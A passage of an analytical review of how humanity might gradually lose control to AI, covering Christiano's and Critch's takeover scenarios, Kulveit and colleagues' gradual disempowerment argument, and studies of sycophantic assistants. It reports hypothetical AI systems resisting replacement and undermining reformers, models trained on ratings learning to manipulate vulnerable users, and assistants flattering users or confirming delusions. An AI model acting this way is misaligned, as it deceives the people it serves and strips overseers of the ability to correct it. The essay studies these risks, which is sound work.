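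AI help with alignment is also least useful where people need it most. SoerenMind, a commenter on *What failure looks like*, thought partly aligned AI could most plausibly help people build better-aligned AI by proposing solutions that people could check. But if people could check such solutions, SoerenMind argued, supervising AI would have been fairly easy in the first place. This is a little too pessimistic, since checking a proof is often much easier than finding it. But where checking is as hard as doing the work, people would have to trust the AI helping them, and developers would have selected that AI by its results too.

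Ngo thought an automated economy might be easier to understand than today's, because planners could track many more statistics and analyse them with better tools. The society in the 2021 story has all those statistics but no independent way to check whether they are still true.

Commenting on Clarke's post, Shah noted that researchers can look inside a neural network far more easily than a human brain. Another commenter, Ofer, replied that it is still easier to find out why a newspaper editor put a story on the front page than why Facebook's algorithm showed someone a post, because the editor can answer questions. Shah expected AI systems to take over one job at a time and to communicate in ordinary language, which would leave institutions about as understandable as they are now, though he didn't consider this a strong argument. Clarke pointed out that organisations of AI systems might not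 need a human-style hierarchy, and that competition might push them towards designs that are harder for people to understand.

### Would competition keep people from stopping?

People who can't judge an AI's work could still refuse to use it, but Christiano expects that they would lose too much by refusing. Clarke gives the example of a police chief who realises that a crime-prediction program is doing harm. If the chief stops using it, reported crime will probably rise and the chief's career will suffer, while other departments carry on as before.

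Ngo doubted that the pressure would be so strong. He argued that the largest technology companies have enormous cash reserves, governments regulate finance and health care heavily, and voters pay so little attention to legislation that politicians hardly need to optimise it. Growing wealth, in his view, should relieve the pressure further. He also thought the United States did not seem very worried about falling behind China. Christiano replied that American policymakers, especially the defence establishment, considered this a serious concern.

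Christiano also argued that if AI makes measurable goals easier to pursue than other goals, organisations with measurable goals will grow faster and control more of the world's resources, even if competition is no stronger than today. Ngo answered that organisations do worse when they chase the wrong number. For example, a company that cares only about growing its revenue is more likely to go bankrupt than one that wants the growth to last. Christiano agreed that firms pursue long-term goals, but pointed out that profit, users and survival are measurable over long periods too. Competition may therefore make organisations less short-sighted without protecting things that none of them needs to survive, such as the public's understanding of its own situation.

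Clarke looks for historical precedents. On one disputed account, farming made life worse for most people for thousands of years, through epidemics, hard labour and a poorer diet. But farming communities grew larger and displaced their neighbours. After some generations they could not have returned to hunting and gathering, because they had too many people to feed and had probably lost some of the skills.

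The colonisation of New Zealand is a closer match. In 1769 the Māori were the only people there. They traded land to the British for metal tools and guns, and each tribe had good reason to, since the Musket Wars devastated tribes without guns. At first the trade made the Māori richer, and about 540 chiefs signed a treaty that they knew would bring more settlers. In 1848 the British bought over 30 per cent of the country for only around 225,000 New Zealand dollars in today's money. Once the British were established, they broke agreements, confiscated land and went to war. By 1872 they had a large share of control over the country's future.

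The Māori case shows that a people can lose control through a series of trades that each seemed sensible, without ever agreeing that this was happening. It is a limited guide to AI, because the Māori had not designed the British and could not retrain them. Clarke also chose cases in which control or well-being was lost, and leaves cases in which similar pressures did not have this result to later work, so the precedents show that such losses can happen but not how often they do.

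### Could people take control back?

Clarke adds two reasons why a society might be unable to reverse course even if it agreed that it should. One is dependence. If researchers found that electricity would eventually make the future worse, people would probably try to modify the grid or discredit the research, but they would hardly give up electricity. The other is the loss of skills. If AI systems did the work of doctors and lawyers, societies would close most of their medical and law schools to save money, and few people would be able to take the work back.

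Critics of this account point out that people can depend on a technology and still improve it. People don't need to abolish AI if they can replace bad systems with better ones. YouTube's recommendation algorithm originally maximised clicks; the company kept recommendations but later changed the algorithm to learn from other kinds of user feedback. Competition, lobbying, disagreement and dependence can delay such changes for a long time but don't make them impossible.

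Christiano largely accepts this. A comment on *What failure looks like* quotes his later view that "misaligned power-seeking is the main way the problem is locked in". He had also told Filan, in the AXRP (2021) interview, that people would eventually be unable to reverse the changes because almost all the "people" doing anything in the world would not want them reversed. By "people" he meant mostly machines. He expected that they could stop any attempt at reversal and that humans would have no other recourse.

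Ngo and Christiano discussed why people could not keep working on alignment and replace the systems later. Christiano answered that they might keep trying and failing, because the problem is very hard or because they do the wrong research. They might also start too late. He found it quite plausible that massive investment in the problem would begin only five to ten years before runaway growth.

A system could resist replacement without valuing power for its own sake. If its goal is a high level of reported safety, and its replacement would report a lower level, preventing the replacement serves that goal. Clarke argues that the system's response would depend on how general it is and how far ahead it plans. A police system that minimises complaints up to the end of each day might offer better protection to residents who don't complain, but it would gain nothing from a long campaign against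 reform. A more general system whose goal included next year's complaints might divide the reformers, undermine their leaders, or cut funding for research into AI that can pursue goals nobody knows how to measure.

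## How institutions could stop depending on people

In Christiano's stories, AI systems pursue something other than what people want, but people could also lose influence to systems that do exactly what their owners ask. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people largely because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideologies survive only if people believe them and pass them on. If AI can fill these roles more cheaply, institutions can carry on without people's help and have much less reason to look after them. The paper calls the resulting loss of influence gradual disempowerment.

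People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott. They also influence them without trying to, because an institution that treats them too badly loses their work, money or cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence is hard to appreciate because nobody has seen a society without it. It also supports the first kind, since a strike hurts an employer only if the employer needs the strikers.

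Suppose a city gets 80% of its budget from taxes on residents' wages. If bad services drive away a tenth of the residents, the city loses 8% of its budget. If AI data centres later pay most of the tax and residents provide only 5% of the budget, losing a tenth of them costs the city just 0.5%. The council then has much less financial reason to keep services good, even if it cares about residents as much as before.

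### The economy

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces. About 60 per cent of GDP pays for labour, a share that has hardly changed in over a century. People can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn a living, and the buyers have money because someone needs their work too.

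Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people moved into more complicated ones. A calculator does arithmetic, but someone still has to know when arithmetic will help. AI may come to do both, which would leave displaced workers with no more complicated tasks to move into.

Several pressures push firms to depend less on people. A firm that waits for human approval is slower than one that doesn't. Training a human expert takes years, but a firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power. Employers must also pay minimum wages and social contributions for human workers, and few comparable rules apply to AI. Workers and firms stop investing in skills that they expect AI to replace, which leaves fewer skilled people and makes AI more necessary.

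Workers could be at risk from AI even while their wages rise. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages grow as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them.

Disempowerment can be relative or absolute. As an example of the relative kind, suppose an economy produces 100 units and people receive 60. It then grows to 1,000 units, of which people receive 100 through shares, welfare payments or a basic income. They are two-thirds richer, but their share has fallen from 60 to 10 per cent. The rest might go into computing infrastructure and calculations that serve no human purpose. In the absolute kind, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford necessities. Only relative disempowerment is compatible with a contented society, because hungry people would know that something was wrong.

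### The state

States have needed citizens to pay taxes, run offices and fight wars. The sociologist Charles Tilly, whom Kulveit and colleagues cite, argued that this need helped make governments more inclusive. A state that wants skilled workers and willing soldiers has reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictatorship has to staff its police with people who might refuse an order or join a coup.

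AI could gradually remove governments' need for people. Taxes on AI profits could replace taxes on wages. Automated surveillance and weapons could replace officers who might disobey, and a government that can predict unrest could stop a protest before it starts. Governments would have ordinary reasons to adopt such systems, including cheaper administration and fear of falling behind rival states.

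Elections could continue and politicians would still pass laws, but they might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing law means. An oversight board might need other AI systems to understand the answers. Politicians and voters would keep nominal authority but have little real influence.

Rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue, offer a partial precedent because they depend less on taxing their citizens and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a "token tax" on AI, uses this comparison to argue that governments should tax AI before they lose their incentive to care for citizens. It says that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about the two Gulf monarchies. Saudi Arabia and Oman are the closer match for a contented society, because they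 show that a state can spend generously on citizens who have little say in how it governs. By contrast, Norway has large oil revenues and a responsive democracy, though it was a democracy before it found oil and it still taxes its citizens' work.

### Culture

Beliefs and customs can spread because they help people or because they exploit people's weaknesses, but so far they have needed people to hold them and pass them on. A belief that badly damaged its followers tended to disappear when their community lost out to others, which put a rough limit on how harmful beliefs could become. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could remove this limit, because systems that write, select and repeat ideas could sustain an ideology even if it harmed everyone who held it. These systems could also test new versions faster than people learn to resist them.

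The paper's early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and these texts ended up in the training data of later models. Models from other companies could then behave similarly after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small and people did much of the spreading, so the example shows only that a cultural pattern can pass from one AI system to another.

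Human culture might flourish while losing influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the situation of the Indigenous peoples of North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before, though their cultures remain marginal in the states around them. Similarly, people could make more music and tell more stories than ever while AI systems supplied most of the news and analysis that shaped public decisions.

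### How losses in one domain weaken the others

Kulveit and colleagues think it can backfire when people use their remaining influence in one domain to defend themselves in another. If AI takes most jobs, voters could make the state tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. That would solve poverty, but citizens would then depend on the state's payments, and the state would no longer depend on their taxes.

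A government that protects people from manipulative AI content gains power over what they read, and so over how they judge the government. Giving voters more direct control over the state would guard against that, but it would also give the beliefs they had absorbed from AI-driven culture more influence over what the state does.

Companies can turn economic power into political and cultural power. The tobacco industry spent decades influencing lawmakers and public attitudes. Companies that profit from replacing people would have the same means and a similar motive, and each success would give them more money to spend on influence.

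### Why obedient AI would not prevent it

None of this requires an AI system to disobey or deceive its owner. A company's system cuts staff because the shareholders want profit. A ministry's system shortens public consultations because the minister wants faster decisions. A resident's assistant finds the cheapest supplier, which has no employees. All three systems could be intent-aligned, and nobody has asked for people as a whole to lose influence.

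One of the paper's authors later added that AI will mostly work for companies, states and other organisations, which serve people less well than they seem to. The authors think that even a fully loyal AI representative for every person might not be enough, though one of them was unsure whether collective problems become easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter. Skilled AI diplomats might end an arms race, or they might find new ways to commit their side to threats in advance.

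The usual statistics would give little warning. Growth, profits and tax revenue could rise, and crime and petty corruption could fall, because AI would make businesses and offices more efficient. In Christiano's 2021 story the reports eventually become false, but here they could all be accurate and still miss people's loss of influence. GDP, for example, measures how much a society produces, not who decides what the production is for.

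This loss need not be permanent. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, people routinely delegate decisions and keep ways of changing the rules later. Kulveit and colleagues give a fuller explanation of why people's influence would shrink than of why it could never return. Their argument for permanence is mainly about the state, because people who cannot strike, withhold taxes or protest effectively have few ways left to force a change.

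### Companies that serve one another

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, had described the economic part of this process four years earlier, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In his story, software that helps managers make profitable decisions turns out to do nearly all of a manager's job, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated firms, in materials, property, construction and utilities, trade more and more with one another. Together with robotic manufacturers, they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. Within a few years, most of these firms have replaced all their workers, who receive generous retirement packages.

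People receive many cheap goods. Regulators can't follow the companies' dealings, which no longer pass through ordinary banks, and board members can't tell whether their own companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". The companies are also hard to sue, because competition law is based on harm to consumers, and consumers are doing very well. By the time people are sure that the companies' objectives conflict with human survival, the facilities are too well defended and too necessary to shut down. The companies then no longer need to please people. They gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies out.

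Critch retells the story with engineers automated before managers, and again with banks that automate themselves and keep up. In the banking version, regulators demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules boom, and stricter countries relax their rules or lose significance. Both versions end the same way as the original. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, who will arrive even if different people lead at different times or someone wanders off and catches up later. He thinks fixing or shutting down a single company would not stop the process, because competition would lead another to take its place.

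### Alignment or coordination?

Christiano objected in the comments that Critch's machines were simply misaligned. He argued that the companies' shareholders did not want to starve, so a system trying to serve them would have used its resources to secure food and water. He asked when a firm stopped benefiting its owners, and why an aligned AI chief executive would not explain to the board what was happening.

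Critch replied that the board would have told the AI to stop consulting it. At first, regular meetings would keep the AI close to the board's wishes. But the meetings would slow the company down, so the board would cut them back, even after the AI warned that its decisions would suit the board less well. Every board would want the others to slow down too, but none would manage to arrange it. Critch considered this mainly a failure to bargain. He also treated alignment as a matter of degree, and pointed out that a number slightly below 1 shrinks to almost nothing when multiplied by itself enough times (0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero).

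Christiano was not persuaded. He considered a system that keeps its owner happy from day to day while drifting away from what the owner really wants to be a standard example of misalignment. He also thought that firms could set aside enough for human needs and stay competitive, because this would cost them very little. Critch agreed about the long run but expected ruthless firms to win early on, before any agreement restrained them.

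Shulman sided with Christiano. He argued that a few governments have authority over the leading AI companies, and that honest AI advisers would tell those governments they were heading for extinction. He thought the governments would then have strong reasons to reach an agreement, much as nuclear powers have avoided destroying one another. Critch put the chance of such a fatal race between two or more cultures this century at 10 per cent or more, and the chance of a takeover by a single power at no more than about 3 per cent.

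Christiano has the better case about Critch's original story. The companies' true objectives in that story are opaque and left over from early training, so the machines are not trying to do what their owners want. Critch's revised version, in which boards knowingly give up control, is harder to dismiss, but it still works only if aligned advisers fail to prevent a disaster that would kill the people they advise.

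Kulveit and colleagues' argument is less exposed to this objection. The governments Shulman describes act because they face death, a threat that is absent in a contented society. If an honest adviser told a minister that citizens were losing influence, the minister might welcome it. Intent alignment protects an AI's operators, but in this account most of the people who lose influence first are not operators.

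### Would people resist?

Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that such accounts leave out most of what sociologists know about technological change. He says that feedback in these accounts always makes matters worse, and that the people in them stand by as if they could not understand their situation or act on it. He calls this technological determinism, the idea that technology develops by its own logic and society merely adapts.

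Jedlička can point to many cases of workers resisting new technology. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike partly to win rules on AI. Jedlička notes that many of the workers AI now threatens are highly skilled and may organise better than the machine-breakers did. Psychologists have also found that people who feel they are losing a freedom often try to restore it. Jedlička can imagine open conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose incomes depend on the technology, and radicals who have lost their jobs or autonomy.

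Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be global. The European Union regulates AI more strictly and protects workers better than the United States does, and the Chinese state keeps tight control over both the technology and public debate. These differences should lead them down different paths. Fear of advanced AI might also change the technology's course before it arrives. He calls this break the social singularity.

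This is a fair criticism of any forecast in which society slides smoothly towards powerlessness. It does less damage to Kulveit and colleagues' main claim, that AI weakens the corrective feedback that used to work. The writers' strike was effective because studios needed writers. Jedlička says the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived, and later rioters may face automated police. As for diverging countries, Kulveit and colleagues worry that states which protect human influence will grow more slowly, so that the strongest economies end up where people have the least say.

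People also need a grievance before they resist. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a future in which people don't revolt because automation at first improves their lives, and governments tax and redistribute the gains. By the time people see what is happening, switching the systems off would make the economy collapse. Jedlička expects generous payments to soften conflict, so those payments could produce the lack of resistance that he finds implausible.

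He concedes that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest broke out, that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order for decades, and that people could still lose control permanently. His mechanisms add possible futures but don't show which is most likely. The disagreement is therefore about whether people will object while employers and governments still need them.

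### Would owners, voters or governments keep control?

One objection to the economic argument is that people who own shares in the whole economy would grow richer as AI did, however little their work was needed. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, who held most of the wealth at the start of the industrial revolution but lost power to entrepreneurs as the economy changed. The example shows that ownership can fail to protect a class, although in that case power passed to other people. Even if today's owners did keep control, a few people would rule and most would still lose their influence.

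Others expect politics to protect people's influence. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, says that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. A reader of *Gradual Disempowerment* asked what would stop a politician from winning office by promising to feed people instead of machines. Hardly anything would stop that politician if people were starving. But if people were prosperous and content while they lost influence, the politician would have to persuade them to oppose the system that made them prosperous.

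Pensioners are a better counterexample. They no longer work, and many receive far more from the state than they pay in tax, but governments still seek their support because they vote. So institutions can serve people whose labour they don't need. However, pensioners live in states that working people finance and staff, and most workers expect to become pensioners themselves. Nobody knows whether votes would count for as much if the whole population were in the pensioners' position.

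Handing decisions to AI may not always reduce people's influence. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that it might increase people's effective control, because aligned AI could be less selfish and more competent than human decision-makers. A council gains influence if its AI carries out its wishes better than its old staff did, provided the council can still change its mind. Kulveit and colleagues accept that it is hard to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces them, and list the distinction among the open research questions.

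### Measuring the loss and slowing it down

When Kulveit and colleagues wrote at the start of 2025, individual people still guided most economic activity, though software already made some choices about trading, logistics and product recommendations. In August 2026, Jedlička judged that protests against AI were not yet large enough to halt its spread.

Labour's share of GDP could be slow to reveal a change, and it doesn't measure who makes decisions. Kulveit and colleagues therefore want new measures, such as AI's own share of GDP, the fraction of major company decisions that AI makes, and the amount it spends without supervision. They would also track how much popular culture people still create, how complicated laws have become, and whether democratic procedures still affect results. These measures are also proxies, and a company could distort them by, for example, having a manager sign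 every AI decision and reporting that people made them all.

Kulveit and colleagues also propose limits on AI's power. Governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict what AI systems may own, and tax AI revenue to support people's incomes and their participation in important work. They expect such rules to be mostly stopgaps. The more a rule reduces profits, the harder companies will try to avoid it, and a country that adopts it alone may fall behind.

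Other proposals would make people more effective. These include making democratic processes faster and more representative, requiring AI to produce laws and scientific results that people can understand, and giving people AI delegates that argue for their interests at machine speed. Better forecasting could show people where a policy leads while they can still change it. Delegates would need to be intent-aligned and also good at reaching agreements with one another, so this proposal needs progress on both Christiano's problem and Critch's.

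Finally, Kulveit and colleagues call for research into "ecosystem alignment", or what it would mean for a whole civilisation of people and machines to serve human interests. They believe people can still intervene, but say nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. Most of their proposals also need governments willing to act, so they are easiest to adopt while governments still depend on the people asking for them.

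## What present systems show about approval and user control

Christiano's argument requires that people can approve of AI behaviour that weakens their own judgement or control. Nobody can yet observe this in a whole society, but researchers can look for it on a small scale, because hundreds of millions of people use AI chat assistants and some of them rate the answers. Wen's misled raters judged answers to set questions, whereas people who ask an assistant for advice are judging answers about their own lives, and often nobody has a correct answer for comparison.

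### An update that users liked

In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its ChatGPT assistant, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it agreed with users or flattered them too much. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

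OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. For the GPT-4o update, it added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that its changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, so the ratings may not have been the only cause. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

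OpenAI's tests before release looked good, but none of those it used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. It also gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it when their ratings, preferences and usage were compared with those for the old one. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone than about flattery. OpenAI released the new version based on the users' approval and later called this the wrong decision.

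The trial with users was poorly suited to finding this fault, because a model trained partly on thumbs-up ratings should do well in a trial that counts them, whether or not its advice has improved. But feedback from users helped expose the problem after the full release. OpenAI has since promised to hold back a release when testers have serious doubts, even if users' ratings are good.

Training on users' ratings can produce worse behaviour than flattery. In an earlier experiment, described in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on ratings from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive them. Even when only 2 per cent of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving properly with everyone else.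 At that rate, a reviewer who read conversations with 50 random users would have a 36 per cent chance of seeing no vulnerable user. Because the users were simulated, the experiment couldn't show how real people would rate such treatment. The GPT-4o update involved real ratings, but OpenAI reported no manipulation as targeted as this.

### Flattery and the willingness to apologise

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested how flattery affects people's judgement. They first measured how often 11 models endorsed something a user had done or planned to do. One set of cases consisted of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers vote on whether the writer was at fault in a quarrel. Readers had blamed the writer in all of them, but the models sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time on average. The models also endorsed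 harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, in 47 per cent of the answers that took a clear position.

The article reports that AI affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. This headline figure appears to be an average gap in percentage points, since the human rate for the Reddit cases was zero.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, each participant imagined being in one of four quarrels where Reddit readers had blamed the writer, then read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of the writer's behaviour. In the third, participants recalled a real quarrel of their own and discussed it with a sycophantic or a disapproving model for eight rounds. All participants then rated how much they had been in the right and how willing they were to make amends, for example by apologising. The table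 shows the difference the sycophantic replies made, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, friendly or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own quarrel, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants preferred the replies that had this effect. They rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality and had more trust in the model that wrote them. In the first and third experiments they were also 13 per cent more willing to come back with similar questions. Many described the sycophantic model as objective, fair or honest, so they seem to have thought they were getting an impartial opinion, rather than knowingly giving up good advice for comfort.

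People trusted a reply labelled as AI-written less than one they believed a person had written, but it influenced them just as much.

Cheng and colleagues compared approving replies with disapproving ones in their experiments, and left out neutral replies because they found that people often took them as approval. Some of the difference may come from disapproving replies making people doubt themselves, and the results don't show whether flattery is worse than no advice.

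Another limit of the third experiment is that no outsider had judged the participants' own quarrels. In a 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues explained that they had deliberately asked about ambiguous and fairly minor conflicts, so some participants may have been in the right. The experiment shows that an assistant can change how people judge their own conduct and be rated more highly for doing so, but not that their judgement became less accurate. The imagined quarrels provide better evidence of error because readers had agreed on who was at fault, though participants had less at stake in them. All three experiments measured what people intended just after reading or talking, and nobody checked whether they later apologised.

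### Ratings from real conversations

Experiments can't show how often people encounter such behaviour in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) classified 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from one week of December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, and the other two had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Suppose someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince them that the forest is only scrubland, pressure them into putting economic growth above wildlife when they don't hold that view, or write a public comment for them that misstates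 their position.

This definition covers whether people understand their options and whether someone else has shaped their wishes, but not whether they can influence the outcome. A person who sees the situation clearly and acts on their own values therefore counts as empowered, even if nothing they do changes what happens.

A conversation rarely shows what a user truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured disempowerment *potential*, or whether a conversation was of a kind that could lead to one of these distortions. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as technical ones, and a stronger one graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. On a test set, more than 95 per cent of its grades were within one level of a human's, which is a lenient standard on a four-level scale.

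Anthropic gives these rates for severe cases in its summary of the study:

| What the conversation could distort | Example of a severe case | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | The assistant confirms a delusion | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | The user relies on the assistant for moral judgements in general | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |

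Mild cases of each kind were much more common, occurring in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software. In some severe cases, Claude told users that relatives or intelligence services really were persecuting them. In others, it called a user's partner a narcissist, or wrote romantic messages and said how many hours to wait before sending them.

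These rates are per conversation, so they don't show how many people had such conversations. Severe cases were more likely when a user was vulnerable or dependent on the assistant, so a small group may account for many of them.

Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 other conversations, from late 2024 to late 2025, that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For each of the three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The pattern held across subjects, so it didn't arise merely because people rate personal conversations more generously than technical ones.

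Users rated conversations well below average when they seemed to have acted on a distorted judgement or sent a message that didn't express what they felt, and some wrote remarks such as "it wasn't me". The low ratings are partly a result of the method, since the researchers used expressions of regret as one of the signs to identify these cases. Users who appeared to have adopted a false belief were less able to see that something had gone wrong, and they still rated their conversations above average.

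People who rate conversations may differ from other users, and those with strong opinions are more likely to leave a rating. Each rating also covers a whole conversation. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a less obliging answer.

It is also unclear what these users approved of. Most had asked for what they got, with questions such as "what should I do?" or "am I wrong?", and Anthropic describes them as voluntarily giving up control. Sharma and colleagues accept that the high ratings might reflect a lasting human wish to defer to someone else. Deferring can be reasonable, as when a patient follows a doctor's advice. A user who likes a well-written message to a sister may be glad of the help, and may have lost nothing if the message is what they would have wanted to say.

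How such ratings affect later models depends on how developers use them. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 test conversations designed to invite disempowering answers, sampled 32 answers to each, and picked those that scored best with a standard Anthropic reward model, which the company had trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers. Users' raw ratings had clearly favored disempowering answers, but selecting more strongly for high reward-model scores made them neither much more nor much less common. The model that graded the answers for disempowerment was inconsistent, so the test could have missed a small effect.

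### Do assistants support their users' choices?

Ratings measure what users like, but not how assistants generally behave when users' control is at stake. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models on six behaviours they expected to support human agency. They define agency as a person's capacity to shape their future deliberately through action. They tested each behaviour with 500 messages from simulated users. OpenAI's o3 model scored each answer by starting from ten points and deducting points for each fault.

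| Behaviour | Average score |
|---|---|
| Respecting the user's values, even odd ones | 42.1% |
| Correcting misinformation | 39.6% |
| Leaving important decisions to the user | 39.2% |
| Encouraging the user to learn | 33.5% |
| Declining to become a partner or personal professional adviser | 33.0% |
| Asking for missing information | 24.2% |

In one test, a statistics student asked for help working out a puzzling result without being told the explanation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked guiding questions and suggested a small experiment, and scored ten. Claude 3 Haiku explained the result and scored zero.

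The scores reflect more than one quality. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at respecting users' values. That test gave the user an unusual priority, such as a love of palindromes, and checked whether the assistant pushed them towards something conventional, such as more money. xAI's models did comparatively well on four behaviours that mostly fit with following instructions, but worst on the two that most require resisting the user: leaving important decisions to the user and declining a close relationship.

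Newer models did better on some measures and worse on others. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 93.5 per cent on declining close relationships, but the later Claude 4 Sonnet scored 12.7 per cent. On asking for missing information, 12 of the older models scored below 10 per cent, while four of the newest scored between 62 and 81 per cent. All the models Sturgeon and colleagues name date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores don't describe the assistants people use in late 2026. But they show that support for users' control can fall from one generation to the next while models become more capable.

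An assistant can score low without failing its user. An experienced user may want an immediate answer based on sensible guesses and find a clarifying question annoying. People also disagree about what supports agency. Sturgeon and colleagues had 468 people score 900 of the answers. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is full agreement, an individual's agreement with the average of the others was only 0.32, while the o3 model's agreement with the human average was 0.58. The researchers advise developers not to train models to maximise these scores. A model rewarded for every clarifying question could learn to ask questions whose answers make no difference.

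### Evidence that assistants can strengthen judgement

The same studies contain evidence that AI can improve people's judgement. Sturgeon and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which conversations with a language model substantially reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, which many researchers had thought almost impossible to change. Sharma and colleagues found Claude confirming such beliefs in some conversations, so assistants can strengthen or weaken them, depending on their training and what users ask for.

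In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants also wrote to the other person in the quarrel. Of those who had received a disapproving reply from the assistant, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received a sycophantic one. People preferred flattery, but only modestly, and a developer could decide to accept a critical assistant's loss of 9 to 15 per cent in rated quality. The risk is that a developer who always releases the higher-rated of two versions, however small the difference, will choose the flattering one.

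Most of the conversations that Sharma and colleagues examined showed no meaningful potential for disempowerment. Anthropic, assessing its own product, says that AI's influence on personal matters is helpful in the vast majority of cases and often empowering, and that sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next. The researchers looked for harm and had no scale for conversations that left users better informed or surer of their own values, so the study can't show whether gains outweigh losses. Among conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe potential for disempowerment became more common during 2025. The researchers couldn't tell whether this was due to a change in the assistant, its users or the kind of people who give ratings.

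Losing a skill does not always reduce a person's control. Sharma and colleagues describe someone who starts using satellite navigation and forgets how to find their way by the stars. They count this as disempowering only if the person needed the lost skill to perceive the world accurately, to judge it by their own values or to act on those values. By that standard, a person who lets an assistant plan journeys may gain control over their time, but one who can no longer decide whether to apologise without asking it has lost a more important skill.

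Trials that follow people over time could help settle the balance. Sharma and colleagues mention two randomised trials from 2025, by Kirk and colleagues and by Luettgau and colleagues, that studied the psychological effects of sustained AI use. Neither found a discernible long-term benefit to well-being. But well-being is different from control, and either could change without the other.

Outside researchers have had little access to the data needed to study this. Anthropic acknowledges that the analyses AI companies publish "often answer the lab's questions". It has piloted a programme in which three outside institutions ran their own studies of how people use Claude.

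### From one user to a society

The effects in these studies concern individuals, and most are reversible. Someone who refuses to apologise after talking to a flattering assistant can ask a friend the next day and then apologise. Sharma and colleagues found longer-lasting damage among users who had apparently ended relationships, lost money or got into legal trouble after acting on beliefs that Claude had confirmed. But even these people lived among others who didn't share the belief and could challenge it.

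None of the studies followed the same users for long enough to show a lasting loss of judgement. Cheng and colleagues measured the effect of a single session, HumanAgencyBench scores one answer at a time, and Sharma and colleagues couldn't link conversations from the same person. Their evidence supports one step of Christiano's argument, that people's approval can rise while their judgement or control weakens. The studies don't test whether AI systems will come to run most institutions, or whether people could then take back control.

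Withdrawing GPT-4o's update was an easy correction, but it still required a standard for judging the model's behaviour and an earlier version to restore. OpenAI's staff could compare the behaviour with a written description of what was intended, which explicitly discouraged sycophancy, and they restored the previous version in about a day. A city that had long depended on its AI systems might have no earlier version to go back to.

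## How this outcome differs from extinction and other catastrophes

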